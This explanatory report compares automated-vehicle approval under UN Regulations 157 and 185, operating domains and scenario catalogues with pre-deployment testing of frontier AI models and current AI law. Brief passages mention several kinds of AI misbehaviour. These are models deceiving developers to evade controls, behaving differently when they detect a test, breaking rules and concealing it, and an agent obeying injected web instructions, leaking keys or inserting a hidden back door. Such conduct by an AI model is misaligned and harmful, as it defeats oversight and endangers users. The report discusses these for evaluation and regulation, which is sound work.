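# What the approval of automated vehicles can teach about testing general-purpose AI

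## How automated vehicles are approved and how frontier AI is tested

Automated vehicles are road vehicles that can drive themselves for part or all of a journey. In most countries, a manufacturer must show that such a vehicle is safe enough before selling it, or at least take responsibility for claiming that it is. United Nations rules describe what the evidence should look like. Developers of the most capable AI models also test their products before release, but this practice is much newer. Companies began it largely on their own initiative, and governments have only recently started to attach legal duties to it. Car approval is therefore a natural model for AI testing, but anyone who wants to copy it needs to know which of its assumptions are suited to cars.

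### Automated driving systems and their route to market

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task while it is active: steering, braking, accelerating, signalling and watching the road. Driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control, differs from an ADS because a human has to keep watching the road. Some ADSs hand the task back to a person in the driving seat when they reach their limits, but a driverless robotaxi has nobody in that seat.

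Every automated driving system on sale is limited to certain conditions. The manufacturer states these as an operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic in which the system should work. One ODD might cover motorways with a central barrier, at up to 60 km/h, in dry weather. An assessor can use the ODD to work out which situations the system must handle and which it need not.

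The assessor then needs scenarios, which are described courses of events, such as another car cutting in ahead. That description isn't specific enough to run as a test, so engineers assign a number to each parameter. For example, the test car travels at 100 km/h, the other car travels at 80 km/h, and the gap between them is 30 metres when the other car starts to cross the lane line. The result is a concrete scenario, which a test team can run in a simulator or on a track. A scenario catalogue is the list of scenarios that a rule or an assessor uses.

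Vehicles reach the market by two main legal routes. Under type approval, an authority checks the evidence before permitting the sale of a vehicle type. The European Union, the United Kingdom and Japan use this system, and the parties to a 1958 UN agreement recognise one another's approvals. In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet national standards. The US regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, checks some vehicles once they are on sale and can order a recall. A regulator that doubts a car's safety can keep it off the road under type approval simply by not approving it, but under self-certification the regulator has to find a fault in a car that people are already driving.

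### UN Regulations 157 and 185

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body within the UN Economic Commission for Europe, writes the international rules. In 2020 it adopted its first binding rule for an ADS, UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping. The original version let a car keep its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead without the driver's attention, but only at up to 60 km/h and on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. In effect, this limited the system to motorway traffic jams. A driver still had to sit at the wheel. When the system approaches its limits, it issues a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. If the driver does not respond, the system ordinarily waits at least ten seconds before starting to stop the car. A 2022 amendment raised the top speed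 to 130 km/h and let the system change lanes.

Because Regulation 157 covers a narrow product, its drafters could list the dangerous things that happen on a motorway (a car cuts in, the car ahead brakes hard, a stationary vehicle appears) and write tests for them. They could also compare the system with a reference driver, a model of how a careful human would react.

UN Regulation 185 is far broader. The forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports, and it covers vehicles with no driver. It applies to cars, buses, lorries and some small four-wheelers, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) by GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of vehicle safety quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced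 at UN* (2026), described the approach as neutral about both technology and use. The drafters therefore could not assume that vehicles would drive only on motorways.

They ask instead for a good deal of evidence about the manufacturer as well as the car. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the ADS. It must show that its test environments, including simulators, are credible and that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk. The ADS must drive at least as well as a competent human. Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data, and the manufacturer must collect and report safety data after release, which is called in-service monitoring. A co-chair of the drafting group told the forum in March 2026 that the texts rely less on strict pass/fail tests than on this monitoring,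 the management system and the safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

As of December 2026, Regulation 185 is not yet in force. UN News expected it to enter into force about a month from June, but the treaty procedure takes longer. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the parties on 30 July 2026, and they adopt it by default unless more than one-fifth object within six months, so it will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027. A party that objects is not bound by the regulation, even if the others adopt it.

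Countries outside the 1958 agreement, including the United States and China, have a parallel text, a Global Technical Regulation under a separate 1998 agreement. Its content is close to that of Regulation 185. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes it as covering a safety management system; testing in simulation, on tracks and on roads; a safety case; and monitoring after deployment. The text takes effect only when a country writes it into its own law. At a drafting session in January 2026, the US representative said his or her government intended to publish the draft for public comment, and the Chinese representative described a national regulation that builds on the draft with more detailed provisions.

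Negotiators from countries that approve cars in advance and from countries that check them afterwards agreed to require roughly the same evidence. So it is at least partly possible to settle what an AI developer should have to show without settling who decides and when.

### What developers test in a frontier model

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can perform many kinds of task, and developers can build them into many products. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced in the legal database AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a similar category, the "foundation model", as a model trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks.

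A frontier model is a general-purpose model among the most capable of its time. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the term "a moving relative benchmark." Lawmakers need a more definite threshold, so California counts any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. The legislature apparently expected that number to become outdated, because the law requires a state department to review the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations belongs in its category of models with "systemic risk."

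Pre-deployment evaluation means testing a model before release to decide whether to release it or what safeguards to apply. Most of this testing covers dangerous capabilities, behaviour or safeguards.

Testers run a dangerous-capability test to learn whether a model could seriously help someone cause grave harm. For cyberattacks, they might place the model in a sealed computer network with hacking tools and record how far it gets in breaking into a target. For biological weapons, they might give it laboratory problems and compare its score with a human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same task. They can also run an uplift study, in which one group of people attempts a task with the model's help and another without it. Good testers try hard to get the model to succeed. They often use a version that does not refuse harmful requests and allow it many attempts, since a determined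 attacker would look for the same advantages. The developer then compares the result with a threshold, ideally one it wrote down beforehand.

Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, which can differ a lot from what it is able to do. A tester might give an agent (a model that takes actions on a computer as well as answering questions) a task that it can finish only by breaking a rule, then check whether it breaks the rule and whether it reports having done so. Deception of the developer is a particular worry. SB 53 counts it as a "critical safety incident" when a model deceives its developer to get around controls and thereby materially raises catastrophic risk, but exempts deception inside an evaluation meant to provoke it. Without that exemption, a developer that tested more thoroughly would have more incidents to report.

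A developer's safeguards are meant to stop people from using a capable model to cause harm. They include training the model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and checking who holds an account. Acting as attackers, testers try to write prompts that get past these safeguards. The useful results are how long a skilled attacker needed and how much dangerous help the attacker got.

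If a model is plainly incapable of helping with a weapon, its developer can rely largely on that finding to argue that the risk of misuse is low. Once the model is capable, the developer has to show that its safeguards prevent misuse and that the model's behaviour makes it unlikely to cause harm on its own initiative.

### Who requires or requests these tests

The European Union has the most developed legal duty to test frontier AI. The binding text of the AI Act, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for the necessary evaluations of a model "in particular prior to its first placing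 on the market" and accepts internal or independent external testing, but it belongs to the preamble, which guides interpretation without creating a duty. Systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

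These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, demand access to a model to evaluate it, require a provider to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. It can also have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

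Most of the relevant providers meet the duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. ActuIA's *European Commission Releases the Final Version of the Code of Good Practices* describes its three chapters, on transparency, copyright and safety. The safety chapter is for models with systemic risk and, like Regulation 185, covers the company as well as the product. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) sets out four responsibilities that a provider must assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

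However, no European official has to approve a model before its release. The provider runs or commissions the evaluation, draws its own conclusion and releases the model, and the Commission can intervene afterwards. This is much closer to self-certification of vehicles than to type approval, which is slightly odd given that the EU relies on type approval for cars.

California relies on disclosure. Under SB 53, a large frontier developer (annual revenue above $500 million) must publish a framework describing how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, applies mitigations, and uses outside assessors. By the time it deploys a new frontier model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which third parties took part. The law prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. It prescribes no particular test or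 passing score, so a developer with a fairly undemanding framework could comply as long as it followed the framework and described it honestly. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, defends this design as a way to gather evidence before lawmakers commit to firmer rules, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

The US federal government requests tests of frontier AI but does not require them, at least on paper. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", and developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release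 it to other trusted partners. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The White House announced on 3 August that its voluntary AI testing framework was final, but did not disclose the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The tests are cybersecurity assessments (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*), so they appear not to cover other risks, such as help with biological weapons. The text was still unpublished in mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and judges models against it, which leaves no outside party to catch a mistake.

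Some critics doubt that the scheme is voluntary. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article as well as the October one, calls it de facto licensing. Two episodes lend this view some support. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and launched it broadly only after the administration had reportedly agreed. Both episodes predate the final framework, and export controls are a separate legal power, so they do not establish how the framework itself works. But they could reasonably make a developer wonder what would happen if it refused. Even if Conner is right, AI developers cannot read the standard before building the product, as carmakers can under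 type approval.

Mandatory federal testing has only been proposed. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a House bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025, that would require pre-deployment evaluation of certain models, and a discussion draft that covers security testing of frontier models. It also identifies weaknesses in voluntary testing: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may cover too few models, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

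### Driving approval as an argument

When an authority approves an automated vehicle, it moves from a finite pile of test results to a judgement about millions of journeys that nobody has driven yet. Regulators seldom spell out what licenses that step. One reasonable reconstruction has six premises:

1. The system operates only in bounded conditions.

2. The test scenarios cover those conditions.

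3. The pass mark expresses acceptable safety.

4. There are enough tests to put a limit on rare failures.

5. Behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use.

6. Monitoring after release catches what the tests miss, and someone corrects it.

Conclusion: the system is safe enough to go on sale.

Cut-ins, where another car moves into the lane just ahead, show how the operating domain, the scenario catalogue and the pass mark work together. Because the original Regulation 157 confines lane keeping to motorways, its drafters know that cut-ins matter and that oncoming cyclists mostly do not. If the catalogue covers cut-ins across the plausible range of speeds and gaps, good results support a claim about cut-ins in general, not just the few that engineers happened to try. The pass mark determines whether the measured results, such as how hard the car braked and how much room it left, are good enough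 for approval. If the mark is too low, a dangerous car will pass even an excellent test programme.

The number of test runs matters because a failure that occurs once in ten million kilometres will almost certainly not appear in a hundred runs. But many runs help only if the simulator resembles the road and the car behaves the same way in both. The other premises always hold only approximately, but monitoring lets a regulator approve a system anyway, provided that errors are found early enough to fix.

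The UN regulations differ in how much they rely on listed scenarios and on monitoring. Regulation 157 can rely on bounded conditions and a list of scenarios because motorway driving is simple enough to describe. Regulation 185 has to accommodate whatever operational design domain (ODD) a manufacturer chooses, including city streets, so even the description of the road has to be negotiated. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that in May 2026 the drafters considered a proposal to count animals as road users, and some questioned whether a vehicle would then have to respond to insects. Because such conditions are hard to define, it makes sense that Regulation 185, the newer of the two, relies more on monitoring.

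General-purpose AI fits the first premise poorly, since the same model may write software for a bank and discuss a stranger's medication. Other parts of the argument may still hold. A test of whether a model can help someone build one particular weapon might have a defensible pass mark even though nobody can list everything else the model does. Conversely, a model with a small, well-defined job might be able to tell when it is being tested (known as evaluation awareness) and behave differently, in which case the fifth premise would fail while the first held. Because each premise can hold or fail separately, the following sections examine each one for general-purpose AI in turn, starting with the bounded conditions.

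## The operational design domain and whether general-purpose AI can have one

The argument for approving an automated vehicle assumes that the system operates only within set conditions, called its operational design domain (ODD). In the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), the boundary is mainly the kind of road, in effect a motorway with no pedestrians, cyclists or oncoming traffic. The amended text relies on this boundary throughout, so it is a good guide to what an ODD is for and to what a general-purpose AI model would lack without one.

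### What an ODD is for

An ODD serves four purposes. Analysts use it to limit which hazards they study, and testers use it to decide what to sample. While running, the system checks whether it is about to leave the ODD, so that it can fall back to a safe state. Regulators can use the ODD to withdraw only part of a permission.

Regulation 157 permits automated driving only on roads closed to pedestrians, so an analyst need not study how the car behaves outside a school at home time. But people do sometimes walk on motorways, for instance after a breakdown, so at up to 60 km/h the car must still avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses in front of it at walking pace. It must also react to a vehicle coming the wrong way in its lane. Restricting the roads leaves one prescribed test for pedestrians, which saves a great deal of analysis but does not prove that the hazard is gone.

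Engineers also derive their test scenarios from the ODD, and they need it to interpret the results. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester tries it on 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. Both calculations are correct, but in Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio of dogs to cats at about 3:4, the classifier's overall accuracy would be 90.7%. Overall accuracy is the sum of *p* × *a* over the kinds of input, where *p* is how often a kind occurs and *a* is how well the system handles it. Tests measure *a*, but only a description of the operating conditions can supply *p*. Testers may include extra rare and dangerous cases, provided they know *p* well enough to reweight the results.

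While the car is moving, software checks whether it is still within the boundary. The driver can switch on lane keeping only if seven conditions hold, including a belted and available driver, a working data recorder, suitable weather and the right kind of road. If any condition lapses, the system must immediately prompt the driver to take over. For an event known in advance, such as the exit on the car's route, the prompt must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. If the driver does not respond, the car slows gently to a standstill with its hazard lights on, and the driver cannot reactivate the system until the next engine start. This works because software can detect the boundary, a driver is usually there to take over, and stopping is usually safer than carrying on.

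Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, puts this kind of check into mathematical form. Engineers choose a set of attributes, such as road type or speed, and the operational domain is every combination of values those attributes can take. The ODD is the subset of combinations in which the system can operate safely. For a traffic-jam system, Shakeri specifies it with three statements:

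- road type = motorway
- pedestrian present = false
- speed < 60 km/h

A car is inside its ODD at a given time and place if every statement is true there. The subset may contain infinitely many combinations, but a computer can check the list of statements because the list is finite.

Finally, if a permission has distinct parts, a regulator can, at least in principle, withdraw one part without withdrawing the whole approval. Regulation 157 divides its permission this way. A system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during an emergency stop, and a car that can change lanes carries the extra letters "LC" in its approval mark. A regulator can also divide a permission by road type. In November 2026, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026), California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, but they kept running on city streets.

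### Gaps in real ODDs

Manufacturers' descriptions are often much vaguer than Regulation 157. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum examined the public descriptions of ten commercial systems from GMC, Tesla and comma.ai, which makes the driving software openpilot. GMC excludes rain and comma.ai excludes heavy rain, but an outsider cannot tell whether they mean different weather. Several descriptions exclude "sharp" curves, although engineers can measure curvature. The companies may have more exact versions internally.

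The researchers then judged 1,500 images, two-thirds of them from comma.ai's own two datasets, against openpilot's published conditions. In the samples from those two datasets, 46.4% and 42.4% of the images fell outside the conditions. These figures may overstate the problem, because half of each sample consisted of images for which different versions of the software gave steering angles more than 45 degrees apart. Such images were rare in the full data and more likely than others to fall outside the ODD. But more than a quarter of them fell inside it, so staying within the stated conditions did not guarantee consistent steering. The researchers even had to count an image of a hiking trail as inside the ODD, because nothing in openpilot's description ruled out hiking trails.

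It would be unfair, then, to hold AI developers to a standard of completeness that carmakers don't meet. A rough description of a model's operating conditions could still be good enough for some of the four purposes.

### Proposals for an AI operating domain

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) proposes applying the ODD directly to AI. Khlaaf objects that auditors mostly test a model's general properties without considering where people will use it. Assessing a general model this way is intractable because it has too many applications, each with its own risks. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs against particular requirements, not flying vehicles in general. By the same reasoning, Khlaaf wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use of a general model.

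The assessors would describe each use under five headings: the application, the people involved, how harm could arise (the "vector"), protected characteristics such as age and race, and the assets at stake. They would work through the combinations, record each hazard, and rate its severity and likelihood, then add mitigations and rate it again until no unacceptable risk remains. In one of Khlaaf's examples, a skin-cancer classifier may miss cancers on darker skin because its training data represents some groups of patients poorly.

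This seems a good way to find hazards but a much weaker way to set a boundary. "Human health" is a heading in a taxonomy, and software cannot check it as easily as a car checks its speed. Khlaaf also leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of each hazard, arguing that the design of a learning system determines how it learns but not what it learns.

In *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) name the two sides of this debate. Downstream safety, the traditional concern of engineers, deals with what happens when a system behaves badly in a particular setting. Upstream safety deals with the model itself, especially its capabilities, before anyone has chosen a setting. They argue that downstream analysis remains essential but has to adapt. They would like it to draw on guidance about how and why general models depart from what people intended. A customer's safety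 case could then build on the developer's, and a sector regulator could work with a national AI safety body. A Chinese governance framework they cite similarly separates risks inherent in a model from risks in its applications.

Safety engineers have good reason to insist on context. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote a standard definition that ties every safety case to "a given application in a given operating environment". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also requires a context but defines it much more loosely. In that paper, a frontier model's context may be a widespread release to many users with open-ended uses. The key elements of the context include who can access the model and how.

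Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, trust the model as little as possible. They would surround it with guards, simpler components that can block or override what it does, and give each guard a very small domain of its own, a "micro-ODD". Their shorter *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024) uses the example of automatic emergency braking for forward collisions on highways below 80 mph. Engineers can verify a radar and a braking rule for that one situation even if they cannot verify the AI that drives the car. But such a guard intervenes crudely. It may brake for a cardboard box, and the car behind may then hit the stopped car.

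The same approach suits some uses of language models. If a model writes a program and a trustworthy tool proves that the program meets its specification, it doesn't matter how the model arrived at it. But no comparable tool can check whether medical advice is sound or a request is honest, so a guard for those would need AI too, and somebody would have to assure that AI as well. Part of Bloomfield and Rushby's distrust rests on the claim that language models have no model of the world, which was contestable in 2024 and is harder to defend now. The case for guards holds without that claim, as long as nobody can show that the model's picture of the world is accurate enough.

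### Risks that belong to the model

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *Frontier AI Regulation* that a model's capabilities can be a reason for concern whatever the developer says the model is for. One example is a model that could enable a non-expert to design and make a new biological weapon. They expect dangerous capabilities to appear unpredictably, sometimes without the developer noticing. They also expect misuse of a released model to be hard to prevent, and models to spread quickly beyond the reach of their safeguards.

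Anderljung and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers asked a drug-discovery system to find the most toxic molecules it could. It identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons, which shows that an assessor can learn little from a system's declared use. Anderljung and colleagues would leave narrow systems like this to more targeted rules, but a declared use is even less informative for a model with thousands of uses. By the same logic, the EU requires providers to evaluate models with systemic risk regardless of how customers plan to use them.

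The best reply from the downstream side is that a capability harms nobody by itself. Whether an answer about a pathogen leads to a death depends on who asked, what equipment they have and whether anyone stops them. A weapons test designed around an amateur working alone already assumes a context. A model that passes every weapons test may also still fail to recognize the symptoms of a heart attack.

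Defenders of the upstream view can answer that a declared use constrains only people who intend to respect it. A driver gains nothing by using lane keeping on a hiking trail, but someone who wants a weapon has good reason to ignore the declared use. Even if every hospital, bank and school assessed its own application perfectly, none of those assessments would cover a person who opens an account to do harm.

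Both replies seem right, because they are mostly about different harms. Accidents in ordinary use depend heavily on the setting, while deliberate misuse depends more on capability and access. Evading human control, which is also on Anderljung and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities, depends more on the model than on the setting too, since a model could do it during a legitimate task. Safety engineers can accept this. Feakins and colleagues build a sample safety case around weapons capabilities and deceptive behaviour. They also suggest that a developer might limit a model's weapons capabilities by changing how it trains the model, long before anyone has chosen an application.

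### A hospital triage tool

Suppose a hospital builds a triage tool on a general-purpose model. The tool reads a nurse's notes on an adult arriving at the emergency department and suggests one of five levels of urgency. The nurse makes the decision.

The hospital can list the hazards in useful detail. The tool might rate a heart attack as minor, or do worse for patients who describe their symptoms in a second language. The nurse might also stop checking the tool's ratings because they are usually right. This tendency, known as automation bias, makes Bloomfield and Rushby wary of relying on human supervision. Testers have the department's past records, so they know roughly how common each complaint is. They can include extra heart attack cases and reweight the results, as Wiesbrock's testers could have done with dogs.

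Ordinary software can enforce much of the boundary. Before the model receives a case, the software can reject a patient under 18 or a record with no blood pressure reading, and return the patient to the nurse's usual procedure. That procedure serves as a safe state because the department already used it before it had the tool. The checks are weaker when the form has no field for the relevant condition. A rare tropical disease that looks like flu would pass all of them, much as the hiking trail did. If the tool handled chest pain badly, the hospital or its regulator could stop its use for chest pain alone.

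This product has an ODD roughly as good as that of many cars, even though the model inside it can also do unrelated tasks. The greater weakness is that the supplier may change the model. Shakeri points out that an ODD is specific to one system and changes whenever that system's sensors or design change. A hospital that rents a closed model may learn little about what has changed, so it would have to repeat its tests after each update or insist on a fixed version. *What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) raises a related concern about clinical assistants: the development of general models is so complex that it can exceed the context-specific bounds of established assurance methods.

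### A coding agent with internet access

Suppose a company gives a coding agent access to its source code, a command line and the internet, and asks it to fix bugs. The task is a poor boundary because fixing a bug may legitimately involve reading documentation, installing third-party software or querying a database. Permissions are a better boundary. If the agent cannot reach the live customer database, an analyst can set aside most of the ways it might delete customer records. But internet access still creates many hazards, because the agent could send out secret keys, download malicious code or follow instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page.

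Testers can draw a fair sample of the ordinary work from old bug reports, but they can't sample the internet the same way because the frequencies of its inputs aren't stable. Attackers change their pages when they learn what works, so the share of dangerous inputs, the *p* in the accuracy sum, depends partly on how good the defences are.

The company can enforce some of the boundary with a sandbox, a sealed computing environment that blocks connections to any address not on an approved list. Like the car's check on road type, this requires no judgement about what the agent is trying to do. But it would not stop the agent from posting a secret key on an approved site. Stopping the agent is also not always safe. If it has only edited a copy of the code, the company can discard the copy, but nobody can unsend an email, and a half-finished change to a database may be worse than either the old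 version or the new one. Regulation 157's treatment of motorway exits suggests that the agent should ask for permission before any irreversible step, early enough that it can halt safely if nobody answers.

A guard can also check the finished code. Bloomfield and Rushby ask that a program do what its specification requires, and that any part of it that does not derive from the requirements have no unacceptable impact. They call this second property innocuity. It matters here because tests for a bug fix would probably not reveal a hidden back door that the agent had added.

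Partial withdrawal is straightforward. If the agent misbehaves online, the company can cut its internet access and let it go on editing code.

### A model with downloadable weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights under a licence that restricts how people may use the model, but a person who wants to break the licence also controls the computer the model runs on.

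An ODD serves none of its four purposes well when users have their own copies of the model. The developer cannot exclude any use from its hazard analysis and has to assume that somebody will remove the safeguards. Some users will do so by accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite evidence that users can unintentionally compromise a model's protections by fine-tuning it, which means training it further for a special purpose. Testers have no record of what people do with their copies. A user can delete a check that the developer builds in, and nobody stands ready to take over from the model. Existing copies keep working even if the developer or a court removes the file from the internet. For the release as a whole, the main evidence left is upstream evidence about what the model can do with its safeguards removed.

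A hospital could still download the same weights and build the triage tool around them, with the same checks on age and blood pressure. Having its own copy would also prevent a supplier from changing the model without the hospital's knowledge. An ODD therefore belongs to a particular deployment of a model, and the same weights can have a good ODD in a hospital but none on the open internet.

### Usage policies and input filters

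Many frontier models fall between these cases. The developer runs the model on its own servers and sells access to a very large number of people. It publishes a usage policy that forbids certain uses and may run an input filter, software that blocks certain requests before the model answers them. Either the policy or the filter could look like a substitute for an ODD.

Like the public descriptions that Hildebrandt and colleagues examined, a usage policy tells customers when they should not use the product. It gives analysts some idea of the intended uses and gives the developer grounds to close an account. Regulation 157 requires more of a manufacturer. The system must not start outside the permitted conditions, and the manufacturer must take measures against tampering and reasonably foreseeable misuse by the driver. A policy without enforcement would fail the requirement on misuse, because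 misuse of a frontier model is highly foreseeable.

An input filter comes closer, because it works while the model is running. Its fallback is also safer than the car's, since declining to answer a question is usually much less dangerous than stopping on a motorway. But a filter has to infer purpose from text, and a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may send exactly the same question. The attacker can also reword the question or divide it into parts that each look harmless, whereas a car identifying the type of road it is on doesn't have to deal with people trying to deceive it.

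The filter is also unlike a proper ODD in that it admits everything it doesn't forbid, whereas Shakeri's specification excludes everything that doesn't meet its listed conditions. Openpilot's ODD included the hiking trail because nothing ruled it out. A developer could make the filter admit only requests of a recognised kind, as the triage tool does with its form. Such a filter would serve quite well as an ODD, but the product would no longer be general-purpose.

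A more promising option is to describe access instead of subject matter, along the lines that *Safety cases for frontier AI* suggests. In Shakeri's notation, the specification for a model with strong hacking skills might read:

- user identity verified = true
- fine-tuning allowed = false
- internet access = false
- misuse monitoring active = true

A server can check each of these statements and refuse service if any is false. The developer can remove one group of users, or one tool, without withdrawing the whole model. The restrictions also make some hazards less likely, although a criminal could still steal a verified account. They help much less with sampling, because even if every user is a vetted security researcher, the testers do not know what those researchers will ask or how often.

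## Scenario catalogues and what they can cover

An operational design domain (ODD) specifies where a car will drive but not what other road users will do there, so engineers write scenarios to describe that. The second premise of the approval argument is that these scenarios cover the conditions in the ODD. How believable that premise is depends largely on how the engineers built the catalogue.

### From a description in words to a test run

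UN Regulation 157 names three critical situations: the cut-in, the cut-out and the deceleration. In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead suddenly leaves the lane, perhaps revealing a stationary obstacle. In a deceleration, the vehicle ahead suddenly brakes.

To turn the cut-in into tests, engineers choose some parameters and give each a range. The result is known as a logical scenario. They then pick values from the ranges to get concrete scenarios. One possible grid, with ranges chosen here for illustration, has four parameters with 20 values each:

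- speed of the automated car: 35 to 130 km/h, in steps of 5
- speed of the other car: 25 to 120 km/h, in steps of 5
- gap between them: 5 to 62 metres, in steps of 3
- sideways speed of the other car: 0.1 to 2.0 metres per second, in steps of 0.1

This gives 20 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 160,000 runs. If each run takes a second of computing, one processor finishes in under two days and a hundred finish in about half an hour. Engineers can also discard the runs for 171 of the 400 pairs of speeds, because the other car is at least as fast as the automated one and the gap never closes. For the rest, they use a model of a careful human driver to determine which collisions the car should have been able to prevent.

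Four parameters leave a lot out. The United Nations text lists 20 across the three situations, including road gradient, lighting and the length of the other vehicle, and allows testers to add more. Adding just road friction and lighting to the grid, at 20 steps each, raises the total to 64 million runs, or about a week on the hundred processors. Using all 20 parameters would give about 10^26 combinations, too many for anyone to run. The regulation's own charts of simulated cut-ins show only five speeds between 20 and 60 km/h, although the amended regulation permits speeds up to 130 km/h.

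City driving needs a much longer list of situations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that operate in a predefined area. Its original text lists some scenarios and requires the manufacturer to generate others for reasonably foreseeable critical situations, using expert knowledge, recorded data, or both. An appendix shows how to begin by matching each kind of object with what it might do, such as a pedestrian crossing away from the crosswalk or a shopping cart rolling into the lane.

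The manufacturer must document its method and support its assumptions with evidence, such as accident research. For critical scenarios, parameter values should not be limited to those in existing databases. This is sensible because the worst recorded cut-in is unlikely to be the worst possible.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026), a paper by employees of the self-driving truck developer Torc Robotics, starts from what the vehicle must be able to do. It lists 21 behaviours, such as changing lanes, turning left across traffic and docking at a depot, and combines each with six layers of conditions: road layout, signs and rules, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving objects, weather and light, and digital information. One combination is a lane change at night, in rain, on a slippery three-lane road, while another vehicle moves into the target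 lane. This makes it harder to overlook a combination of familiar things, but somebody still has to write down the behaviours and the layers.

### How the choice of parameters distorts the result

Every parameter engineers leave out becomes an assumption. If the grid has no parameter for the other car's acceleration, the simulator will probably hold that car's speed constant. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (de Gelder and Op den Camp, 2024) measured how much such assumptions matter.

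The researchers used drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles on German motorways and selected 362 cut-ins, 819 cut-outs and 482 cases of hard braking. None of the recordings contained a collision or near-collision, so they made the situations more dangerous by simulating each one ten times with the following car between 0.2 and 2 seconds behind. Then they replaced the recorded movements with simplified versions described by a few parameters, and ran the simulations again. They used four driver models and three definitions of failure, one of which was a collision.

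With a good simplification, a car should fail in the same cases as in the recorded version. The researchers therefore calculated recall, the share of failures in the recorded version that also occur in the simplified one, and precision, the share of failures in the simplified version that also occur in the recorded one. Low recall is more dangerous because the catalogue then misses failures, while low precision makes a safe car look unsafe.

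Both problems occurred. Simplifying the cut-in to an instant lane change gave the following car less time to react, and usually produced many false failures in simulation. For a braking car ahead, a simplification similar to the one in Regulation 157 missed many real failures. This simplification describes the braking by its starting speed, final speed and average deceleration. Averaging probably hides the moments when a real driver brakes hardest.

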